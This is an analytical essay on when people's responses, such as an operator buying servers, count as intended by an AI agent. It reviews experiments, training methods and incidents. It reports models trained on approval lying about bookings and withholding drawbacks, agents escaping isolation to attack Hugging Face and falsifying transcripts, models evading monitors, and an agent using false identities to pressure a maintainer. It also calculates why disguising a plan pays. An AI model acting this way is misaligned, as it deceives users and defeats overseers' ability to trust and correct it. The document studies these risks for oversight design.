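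Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as having little freedom to refuse an order, while a person who obeys an AI could have refused. This resembles Hart and Honoré's view that a free human act breaks the causal chain. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure perceived control directly. Whatever the reason, reviewers who follow their instincts may attribute too little to an AI that works through people. The AI that ordered the break-in planned on Henry's obedience, so the hacking is attributable to it under the narrow test, yet people gave it just over half the maximum rating as a cause.

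The foreseeability ratings give a reason for caution about the wide test, because people may judge what an agent foresaw partly by how much they hold it responsible. An AI that hacks a bank should be about equally able to predict the losses whether or not someone told it to hack, but the ratings were 52 when it was following orders and 69 when it had chosen the method. This difference did not recur in the fourth experiment, which added the AI's developer to the story. People also say more readily that Knobe's chairman knew the programme would harm the environment than that he knew it would help.

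The way an incident report describes the AI can also affect how much people see the user as a cause. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this change lowered his causality rating from 51 to 25, although his own actions were the same. An investigator who describes the software in detail may therefore unintentionally make the human seem less important.

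### Do people think machines have intentions?

Reviewers seem quite willing to think of an AI as wanting or knowing things. The narrow test would be hard to apply if they weren't. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with AI. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Each participant read one of the twelve combinations and answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

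What Jarvis knew affected people's judgments far more than what kind of agent he was. Allowing for the other factors, his knowledge accounted for about 19% of the variation in how wrong people thought his action was and 22% of the variation in blame, while the kind of agent accounted for 0.1% and 4%. People were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say it of the human, and they didn't switch to the more cautious phrase "had information" when they had the choice.

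A result about desire is more troubling for the narrow test. People agreed more strongly that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute when the story said he knew about the pollution, although he was only trying to grow more potatoes. Their average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so most did not confuse knowledge with desire. Still, a reviewer who learns that an agent predicted a purchase may take that as a sign that it wanted the servers, and some of the difference between the narrow and wide tests would then disappear in practice. Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally, but their analysis covers only knowledge and desire.

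Unexpectedly, when the robot knew about the pollution, people blamed it less if the harm happened than if the rain prevented it. The researchers suggest that after real harm, people look for a human who is responsible. The difference was only just statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, reviewers may be too lenient toward an AI when harm actually occurs, which is when their judgment matters most.

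The Knobe effect seems to extend to some machines but not others. *You Did That on Purpose!* found it for a human and an android robot, but not for a less human-like humanoid robot. *The Group Knobe Effect* found it for groups of people, which have no single body or mind, so a human appearance can't be essential. We can't confidently predict from these results whether the effect extends to a scheduling agent that exists only as text on the operator's screen.

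### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares an AI whose plan relies on a person's response with an AI that only foresees the response. In the stories about the chairman and Jarvis, the side effect is pollution, not a person's decision. The stories about Henry Brown come closer, but the AI's goal in both versions is for him to get money, and the versions differ in how specific its instructions are. He also commits a crime, whereas the operator is entitled to buy servers.

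A direct test would give each reader one of two stories, in which the agent either planned the purchase of servers or merely expected it. Both stories would have the same report and operator. Readers would be asked separately whether the agent wrote the report in order to get servers, whether it obtained them, and whether it deserves blame. If the difference is about as large as the one Feltz and May found in cases without contact, 0.41 standard deviations, about 95 readers per story would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The test should also tell some readers that the servers were useful and others that they were wasted. If readers attribute the servers to the agent that merely expected the purchase only when the servers were wasted, the company will have to keep the outcome from its reviewers until they have judged the plan.

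## What does training do to an AI's reliance on human responses?

If reviewers find it hard to judge an agent's plan, a company might prefer an agent that has no reason to plan a purchase. Developers can try to build one by using the narrow test as a design rule, so that nothing the agent gains in training depends on the operator's purchase. But training can also favour a style of report because operators buy servers after reading it, even if the agent never represents a purchase.

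### Cats and pandas

The recommender discussed earlier can get more clicks by changing a user's opinions so that she is easier to suit, but its designers want it to get clicks by finding posts that suit her as she is.

Everitt and colleagues separate the two with a *nested counterfactual*, such as the number of clicks a political post would get from a user who had the opinions that apolitical posts would have given her. No real user is in that position, but a model with equations still gives a number.

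A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes a recommender that can get more clicks by changing a user's tastes. It lines up five posts, each linked from the one before. The user follows a link to a cat post half the time. She follows her first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but if she does, she becomes fond of pandas and follows every later panda link. Five cat posts get an expected 0.97 clicks and five panda posts get 2, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows pandas. If it must assume that her tastes won't change, it expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts and shows cats.

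### Delicate parts of the world

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this idea into a general training method. They divide the world into an ordinary part, which the agent may use freely, and a *delicate* part, which it should not use as a means to an end. Something is delicate if it is both hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since ranking them may be unethical and someone who sets out to distort them can do damage.

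Designers may also leave something out of the reward because they have given the decision to someone else, much as judges may have to apply the law and ignore its political consequences. The operator's purchase is an example, because the company knows roughly what servers are worth but has left that decision to her.

The method scores each action as if the delicate part had turned out as it would have under a default action. Let *a* be the action, *ā* the default, and Z_ā the state the delicate part would have been in under the default. Then:

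Score(*a*) = E[U(*a*, Z_ā)]

E is the average across settings, and everything outside the delicate part responds to the real action. The exact objective is this score minus the default's score, but subtracting the same amount from every action doesn't change which is best. For an agent that acts repeatedly, the calculation also assumes a policy for its later actions. Under this objective, no path runs from the action through the delicate part to utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate part.

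In the server cases, we treat the purchase as delicate and set the default to silence or, for the fourth agent, to not running the forecast. Neither default leads to a purchase, so P is 0 in every path-specific score.

| Agent | Ordinary expected utility | Path-specific score | What it now does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned purchase | Report 7.8, silence 4 | Report 3, silence 4 | Stays silent |
| Expected purchase | Report 4, silence 0 | Report 4, silence 0 | Reports |
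| Double motive | Report 12.8, silence 4 | Report 8, silence 4 | Reports |
| Forecast | Run 5, don't run 0 | Run −2, don't run 0 | Doesn't run it |

The agent with the double motive still answers the operator, but it would no longer send a reminder to a hesitant one, because the reminder lowers its score by 1 and a purchase adds nothing. The forecast agent's behaviour also changes, even though it never intended the purchase under Ward and colleagues' definition. With these defaults, the path-specific scores equal those used in the deletion test, so the method removes reliance on the purchase as well as intention. The result is the same whether the modeller draws the purchase as an effect of the agent's decision or of the report's arrival, because the method cuts both arrows.

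The choice of default matters most for the forecast. Suppose the company has always run the forecast, and the designers make running it the default. The purchase then counts as given, so running the forecast scores 5 and the agent runs it. Farquhar and colleagues think the most principled default is a policy the designers trust, if the designers can simulate where it would lead. Otherwise, they suggest either using a rule for how the delicate part changes by itself or freezing that part in its present state.

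An agent trained this way is as indifferent to bad purchases as to good ones. In an earlier example, an agent that lost 10 for every purchase it caused did best by reporting the delay and disabling the order form. With the path-specific score, the agent gets 4 for reporting alone and 3 if it also disables the form, so it leaves the form alone. This avoids the clingy half of Turner's trade-off. But the agent would send the same report if the purchase were going to bankrupt the company. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, think that indifference to people's preferences is often better than an incentive to preserve them, because people sometimes change their minds after hearing good arguments.

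Freezing the delicate part can also let an agent benefit from its own accidents. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns it 1 and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. An agent scored as if the person stays where they are takes the long path, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one. That seems reasonable, just as the scheduling agent may use servers that the operator bought unprompted. But the agent also takes the short path after knocking the person in by accident, because the result of its own mistake becomes the new baseline, as with Krakovna's open door. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, its average return rose from 1 to 1.43.

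### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a small neural network picks an article type for each user who turns up, and gets a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Clicks make that type of user more loyal, so they turn up more often. Users also become more interested in whatever they are shown.

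The recommenders learn from each step's clicks. Every ten steps, a procedure called *population-based training* also replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful ones. This can favour a recommender that has made its users more predictable.

The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as ordinary, on the assumption that a recommender may win loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change people's tastes. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which recommenders get copied. They compared six conditions, with 100 runs of 2,000 steps:

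- ordinary training
- scoring with preferences fixed at their starting values
- scoring with the preferences that random recommendations would have produced
- scoring with preferences that follow a simple rule, under which each user's favourite topic grows slightly more attractive at every step
- *context swapping*, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves recommenders between separate copies of the simulation so that none stays to profit from the users it has changed
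- random recommendations with no learning

All three path-specific versions reduced preference drift by a similar amount compared with ordinary training, though the version based on random recommendations did marginally better. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

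But none of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, since users in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing each user her favourite topics, and this alone can change her tastes considerably.

### When indifference is safe

Removing an agent's incentive to influence something therefore makes the agent safe only if any influence it still has is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world *stable* if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but doesn't break when used as a mallet. The users' preferences in their simulation are not stable.

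It is hard to prove that something is stable, though one counterexample can show that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others push them in many directions. They also point out that the content a person finds most interesting could happen to be what would radicalise them.

Newer work on recommender systems gives some reason to worry that they change people's tastes. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users who saw only action and horror films came to rate those genres more highly, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The users were language models, so this is weak evidence about people. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a user who gradually cuts back on a platform returns to her original opinion.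 Whether people's opinions stay stable may therefore depend on whether they can leave, and an operator can't easily stop reading her agent's reports.

Whether her spending is stable depends on how she responds to the reports. If she checks each one against the budget, an indifferent agent will seldom cause a bad purchase, but an honest and indifferent agent could still lead her to buy far too many servers if she buys whenever she sees the word "late".

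Armstrong and Gorman had criticised an earlier design of this kind, which appeared in Carey, Langlois and colleagues' *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020). Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive sword. The player loses, concludes that the sword is the key to winning, and buys it. Designers can stop rewarding the game for changing how the player ranks swords. But the match also changes what the player knows about the game, so it isn't clear what "everything else being equal" means.

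In reply, defenders of the criticised paper accepted that an agent may still influence something as a side effect. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name of the control incentive partly to make this clear. The critics answered that the danger was greater, because if the protected variable carries information about the agent's utility, the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating that variable on purpose.

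### What experiments can't measure

To score a report, the designers need to know what would happen if the agent sent it but the operator behaved as if it hadn't. They can sometimes work this out for a single step. Farquhar and colleagues note that over several steps no experiment can measure the effect in general, because one event may influence the outcome both through the delicate part and around it. For example, an operator who reads a report may reschedule other jobs, which the agent is allowed to benefit from, and may also buy servers. To separate these effects, an experiment would need her to both read the report and not read it, which is impossible.

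A simulation can, and so can a calculation with strong enough assumptions, though these may be wrong. Designers also need a causal diagram, a way to observe the delicate part, and a decision about what to treat as delicate. They can include too much or too little. If every human response is delicate, including what the operator learns, the agent gains nothing by answering her. If only purchases are delicate, the agent can still gain by persuading another team to give up its machines.

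Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that needs no such counterfactual. The agent learns only from rewards for its present action. One of these comes from an overseer, who bases it on how useful the action looks for the future, without seeing what the action leads to. The agent therefore has no incentive to arrange later events, but it still has an incentive to make a good impression on the overseer.

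In one of their experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests. With the new method, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code. In the server case, the method would give the agent no reward when servers arrive. But an overseer who expects the purchase and likes the idea could reward the report for that reason, so the agent might still learn to prompt purchases because a person had judged this useful. The researchers also say the method can't cure *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step.

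### Selection without a plan

Krueger and colleagues built their simulation to study incentives that designers overlook. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the training method would lead a capable learner to that behaviour, and *hidden* if not. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. A small change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the measure of success stays the same.

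Their clearest demonstration is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. Constant cooperation earns an average of 0 per step, and constant defection earns −0.5. The researchers trained the learner to consider only the present step, so it should defect. Learners trained alone nearly always did, but when they added population-based training with large populations, the learners often cooperated.

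The learner's entire policy was one number that set its probability of defecting, so the policy couldn't contain a forecast of the next step or a plan to improve it. Cooperation spread largely because cooperators had higher scores when the training procedure copied the best learners. The effect doesn't require copying. Learners trained with Q-learning, a standard method that has no copying step, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. The method had counted a correlation between their past and present moves as a benefit of cooperating.

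The same thing could happen with servers. Suppose a company runs 20 copies of its scheduling agent, and each month a manager replaces the four copies whose jobs are most delayed with duplicates of the four whose jobs are most punctual. Four of the original copies happen to describe delays in alarming terms, which leads their operators to buy more servers, so their jobs finish first. If the alarming copies always rank in the top four and never in the bottom four, there are 8 of them after one month, 12 after two, and 20 after four. None of them has predicted that its operators would buy servers, and the manager only wanted punctual jobs.

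### Training on approval

Language models can learn from people's responses in a similar way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted to book tickets, but the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather. When the researchers filtered out harmful conversations during training, the model stopped lying about bookings but discouraged more users from making them.

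In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers concede that this setting is unrealistic and find it more plausible that a few real users reward bad advice. In a simulated therapy setting, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to such users even when they made up only 2% of the total, while treating the others properly.

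OpenAI met a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

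Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released it because a small group of users had tried the model and liked it. Keeping the model that people respond to best is a human version of population-based training. Removing the ratings from the reward would not by itself have stopped this selection.

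### Whose intention?

In the case of the 20 copies, neither test attributes the purchases to an agent, because the agents neither intended nor foresaw them. The manager did not intend them either, and foresaw them only if she noticed the reports' effect. Yet the agents' capacity still grew through their own conduct, which the restriction was meant to prevent.

A language model may be different because it can represent people, so training might give it a plan as well as a habit. Williams and colleagues let a model trained in the therapy setting write out private reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, often showed a willingness to manipulate users for their supposed benefit, and only rarely stated a harmful aim. If this reasoning is genuine, the model intended some of the users' responses, and those are attributable to it under the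 narrow test. But the training had rewarded the advice and not the reasoning, so the reasoning may be a justification for something the model would have done anyway.

OpenAI certainly sought its users' approval, but nothing suggests that it wanted them to act on impulse. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but knowing about a risk doesn't amount to expecting the result. The strongest criticism is that OpenAI should have foreseen what happened, and neither test covers a failure to foresee. A developer that trains on the same signal now has much less excuse for not expecting the same result.

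The company could cover such cases by adding a *selection test*, checking whether training would still have produced the behaviour if the person's response had not raised the system's score. In Williams and colleagues' smoking example, it probably would not have, because users who smoked gave higher ratings. With GPT-4o, training favoured whatever earned a thumbs-up, and any impulsive act that followed was a side effect unless it also improved later ratings. The test is far too broad on its own. People also reward clear and accurate answers, so nearly everything a chatbot learns from feedback would count. It is more useful if it applies only to responses named in a restriction, such as purchases.

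Farquhar and colleagues' experiment shows how to do this. They trained some recommenders that benefited from changes in users' preferences and some that didn't, and the difference in drift between the two groups is roughly the amount that training selected for. The company could do the same with its 20 copies by ranking one group on whether jobs actually finished on time and another on when each job would have finished on the existing machines. If alarming reports spread only in the first group, they spread because of the purchases they prompted.

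## Can the test be applied to present AI systems?

The formulas for intention start from what an agent believes and values, which nobody can observe directly in a language model. But an auditor can change the agent's situation and watch what it does, and Ward and colleagues use this approach to turn the guarantee test into an experiment. The auditor records how a system acts, fixes the outcome in advance, and checks whether the system acts differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting.

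To test the scheduling agent, the auditor could run the same job twice, the second time adding a note to the agent's files that the operator will buy servers tonight whatever she hears. An agent that wrote to get her to buy servers no longer has a reason to write, but one that was answering her question still does. The answer will probably change, because the job may now finish on time, so the auditor should check whether the agent writes at all before comparing the wording.

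### The coin, the ambulance and the banana

Ward and colleagues (2024) first apply the method to an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put it directly in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for running right. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course for a nearby coin, so it intended to get the coin.

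The first verdict is weaker than it looks, because fixing a single outcome misses cases where the system acts for two reasons. A strict test requires the auditor to fix every combination of outcomes, and ten outcomes have 1,023 combinations. Ward and colleagues accept that this is infeasible in practice.

In another example, a user tells GPT-4 that he may be having a heart attack and asks if he should chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 tells him to chew the aspirin unless he is allergic to it. By the behavioural test, its first answer was intended to make him get medical help, and his getting help is a human response in the sense used here.

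In another exchange, the researchers instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user mentions a banana straight away, GPT-4 agrees that it is a great choice and stops hinting, but if he mentions an apple, it keeps hinting. The apple case shows that GPT-4 doesn't stop whenever the user names a fruit. When the researchers add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 tries to get him to say "monkey" first and then moves on, as expected if "monkey" is a means.

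### The translation

The method gave an unclear result when GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, at a user's request. The researchers then fixed the outcome by having the user add that he already knew how to make C-4, and GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed, so a literal reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach him to make explosives.

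Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach him how to make it. Or it may have understood from the start, and the mention of the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they think the teaching may have been intentional. That doesn't clearly follow, since a translator who knows what a text is for may still intend only to translate it.

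An auditor usually fixes an outcome for a language model by telling it something, but that statement can also change what the model understands or cares about. It would help to add a control in which the user names C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name would explain the refusal, and the test would give no reason to think that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

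These exchanges were demonstrations, not a measured study. Ward and colleagues treat any difference in meaning between two replies as a change of behaviour, but a language model can give different replies to the same prompt by chance. Suppose an agent sends an unrequested report in 80% of ordinary runs and in 60% of runs where the purchase is guaranteed. An auditor would need about 80 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

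### A larger test on newer models

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) comes closer to such a measurement. The researchers gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent is allowed to scale services down or request an extension, but it can also take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. The researchers varied the conditions one at a time and ran each combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

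Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table compares four of the eight conditions. (The two middle figures follow from the percentage differences that the researchers report.)

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Works | 4 |
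| Allowed, useful | Works | 17 |
| Allowed, useless | Works | 1 |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 37 |

Comparing useful and useless shortcuts resembles the guarantee test, because in both an agent that still acts the same way must have had some other reason. The agents almost stopped using the shortcut once it gained them nothing, and telling them that the task was critical made no difference. This is fairly good evidence that they used the shortcut as a means, not out of habit or misunderstanding, though the researchers warn that their comparisons don't rule out every other cause.

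The study involved no live users, so it provides little evidence about plans that work through people. But one of its well-behaved runs shows why such plans are hard to judge. When the official procedure was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported that it was 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. The benchmark rightly counts this as obeying the rule, but an agent that wanted a manager to move the credits would write the same report. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced the number of runs with shortcuts from 13 of 18 to 4. Companies should offer that option, but they would then need to know what agents intend their reports to achieve. The researchers could test this by guaranteeing the transfer in advance and seeing whether the agent still reports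 the shortfall.

### Measuring from conduct alone

The behavioural test needs someone to rerun the agent in a changed situation. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, instead compare what an agent did with everything it could have done. Let P be the probability that the agent's policy leads to a given event, and let Pmax and Pmin be the highest and lowest probabilities that any available policy would produce. Then:

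Intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

Scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin

A quotient near 1 means the agent acted almost as if it were trying to produce the event. The scope measures how much the agent's choices mattered. If the scope is small, the quotient shows very little.

Their example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The quotient is 0.73, but the scope is only 0.18, because by then no driver could have done much. The researchers therefore generate similar scenarios with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrians. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient averages 0.84 and the scope reaches 0.50, which by their chosen thresholds counts as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. Of two other driving programs, one scores 0.14, which is evidence against intention, and the other stays at 0.53 after 100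 scenarios, which is inconclusive. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, recommends the same measures for determining responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

The quotient doesn't distinguish between the two server purchases. Suppose the operator would buy servers 95% of the time after the most alarming honest report, 80% of the time after a plain one, and 30% of the time after one that mentions the cheaper method. The plain report then scores (80 − 30) / (95 − 30) = 0.77, just above the threshold of 0.75 used for the car. It scores 0.77 whether the agent wrote it to get servers or to answer a question briefly. The calculation doesn't include what the agent gains, so a side effect can score as high as an intended effect. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their method has no access to the agent's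 beliefs.

The method also requires an accurate model of the environment. Even the street scene, with one car and one pedestrian, had about 120,000 states. No one is close to being able to model everything an agent might write to its operator and how she would react. The method is more promising for a fixed menu of messages, where a company could estimate the probability of each response from past purchases.

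*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test that rates a whole system, not a single act. Assessors would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of five properties: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence. The average score would put the system at one of five levels, and systems at higher levels should get more oversight. As an example, Chiappetta and Mahari give an imaginary contract-drafting assistant a score of about 3, which puts it at the second-highest level.

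The paper proposing the test describes it as a proposal and "not a validated benchmark". Nobody has yet shown that different assessors would agree on the scores, and a system might behave differently while being assessed. Averaging the scores also hides the difference between purpose and foresight. An agent that scores 4 for purpose, 1 for foresight and 2 for everything else gets 2.2, and so does one that scores 1 for purpose and 4 for foresight. A company choosing between the narrow and the wide test would need the separate scores, but even then it wouldn't know whether an agent sought a particular purchase. The proposal is more useful for showing that developers can lower some scores by design. For instance, a scheduling agent that is allowed to write only when asked can't send the unrequested report in the planned purchase.

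### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and auditors can often read it. If an agent has written "she will buy servers if I mention the delay, so I'll mention it", the auditor hardly needs a quotient to tell whether the agent intended her to buy them.

Investigators relied on such records after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had launched a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,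 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to the test.

The reasoning explains why. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a code it was supposed to obtain by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, so they needed a way to make their method look legitimate. Their conduct fits this account. The attack subsided partly because many runs had ended, and partly because it had turned up nothing that helped fool the scorer.

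The agents also worked on falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsified passages. In the cases they saw, the written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people. But people read the transcripts too. Suppose OpenAI had a rule against misleading its staff, and an employee believed a falsified passage. Under the narrow test, that false belief would not be attributed to the agent, because its plan only required fooling the scorer. Under the wide test, it would be attributed to the agent if the agent foresaw that staff might read the passage. This seems to clearly favour the wide test, since investigators need reliable records regardless of whom the forgery was meant to fool.

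The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone recorded it. That makes the reasoning more credible, but an agent that expects an audit may be more careful about what it writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose without getting caught, the monitors missed it, and it could also sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The results show that a clean reasoning record is now weaker evidence than it was, but they don't show that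 Astra hides its plans in ordinary use.

The absence of a plan from an agent's recorded reasoning is weaker evidence that it had no plan if agents often leave their plans out. As a made-up example, suppose an auditor thinks an agent is equally likely to have planned a person's purchase or only expected it. If agents that plan a purchase mention the plan in their reasoning 90% of the time, and other agents never mention one, then finding no plan in the record lowers the probability that the agent had one from 50% to about 9%. If agents with a plan mention it only 40% of the time, the probability falls only to about 38%.

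An agent's written statements can also be misleading. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call reasoning "defeasible evidence", meaning evidence that other facts can overturn. In one of their runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro modified the controls that were due to shut down a job and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. The researchers don't conclude that it lied.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's written reasoning. One is to ask the model afterwards. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude models for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but replaced the reply with a random word. The models typically said, correctly, that they hadn't meant to say the random word. This is encouraging, but recognising that a word came from outside is probably easier than knowing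 which of two reasons produced a report. An agent that wanted the servers would also have a motive to give the other reason.

Another method is to look at the model's internal activity. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a program trained to estimate from that activity how settled an agent's next action was. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. But when the researchers pushed the activity in a direction associated with a particular action, the agent switched to that action in only 3.6% of cases, and a random push of the same size worked equally often. A signal can evidently predict an action without controlling it. The narrow test also depends on what an action is for, which can't be determined from how settled the action is.

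### The maintainer who refused

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported tests in which an AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. The maintainer, who decides what goes into a shared program, refused.

This agent did try to work through a person. If the maintainer had been certain to agree anyway, the agent would have had no apparent reason to invent people. By the guarantee test, it therefore intended the maintainer to agree. It also intended the maintainer to believe that the identities were real, because the pressure would hardly have worked otherwise. A tester could check this by rerunning the case with a maintainer who agrees at the first request. If the agent no longer invents identities, it was using them to get agreement. If it still does, it may be in the habit of working under assumed names, which would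 be a different fault.

Whether the failed attempt breaks the rule depends on whether the rule forbids only getting agreement or also trying to get it. The maintainer never agreed, so on either test there is no agreement to attribute to the agent. But if the agent thought the maintainer might give way, it was still trying to get agreement, like a scheduling agent that reports a delay on a day when the operator is unwilling to buy. A company that forbids its agent to *obtain* something through other people should also forbid it to *try*. Otherwise, whether the same conduct breaks the rule depends on how firm or trusting those people are.

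Part of the plan may still have worked. If the maintainer believed for a while that the identities belonged to real people, that belief was an intended response. A rule against deceiving people would cover it, whatever the maintainer decided next.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to establish, among other things, whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. This is especially useful to know after a refusal, because an agent that would have moved on to threats is more dangerous than one that would have given up.

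### Plans that look like by-products

The maintainer's case is easy because false identities have few innocent uses. An agent that knows it will be held responsible only for the responses it intends has a reason to choose methods that do have innocent uses. Without saying anything false, it can wait until the operator asks about the job, or pick whichever useful task leads to a purchase. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, cite work by Dogra and others in which language models used careful phrasing to change how legislation would be interpreted while keeping every statement literally accurate.

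The July incident shows agents reasoning in much this way. They could already produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would take into account how they had got them, and they called such a scorer "causal". So they put most of their joint effort into making a forbidden route look like the permitted one. An overseer who applies the narrow test is also a causal scorer, because she objects to the servers if they were the plan but not if they were a by-product.

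The server model roughly illustrates the incentive. The planned purchase was worth 7.8 to the agent, and silence was worth 4. Suppose the company subtracts 10 whenever it discovers a plan, and that it discovers 90% of open plans but only 20% of disguised ones. Suppose also that disguising a plan reduces its value to the agent by 0.5. An open plan is then worth 7.8 − 9 = −1.2 and a disguised one 7.8 − 0.5 − 2 = 5.3, so the agent does best by disguising its plan. The company would have to discover about a third of disguised plans before silence became the better choice. If the company also trains its agents on these penalties, the training may favour disguise even in agents that never do this calculation.

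The wide test counts a purchase the agent foresaw, whether or not the agent intended it, so the agent gains nothing by disguising its plan. To avoid attribution, it would have to hide that it foresaw the purchase, which is harder when an auditor can see that anyone who knew the operator would have predicted it.

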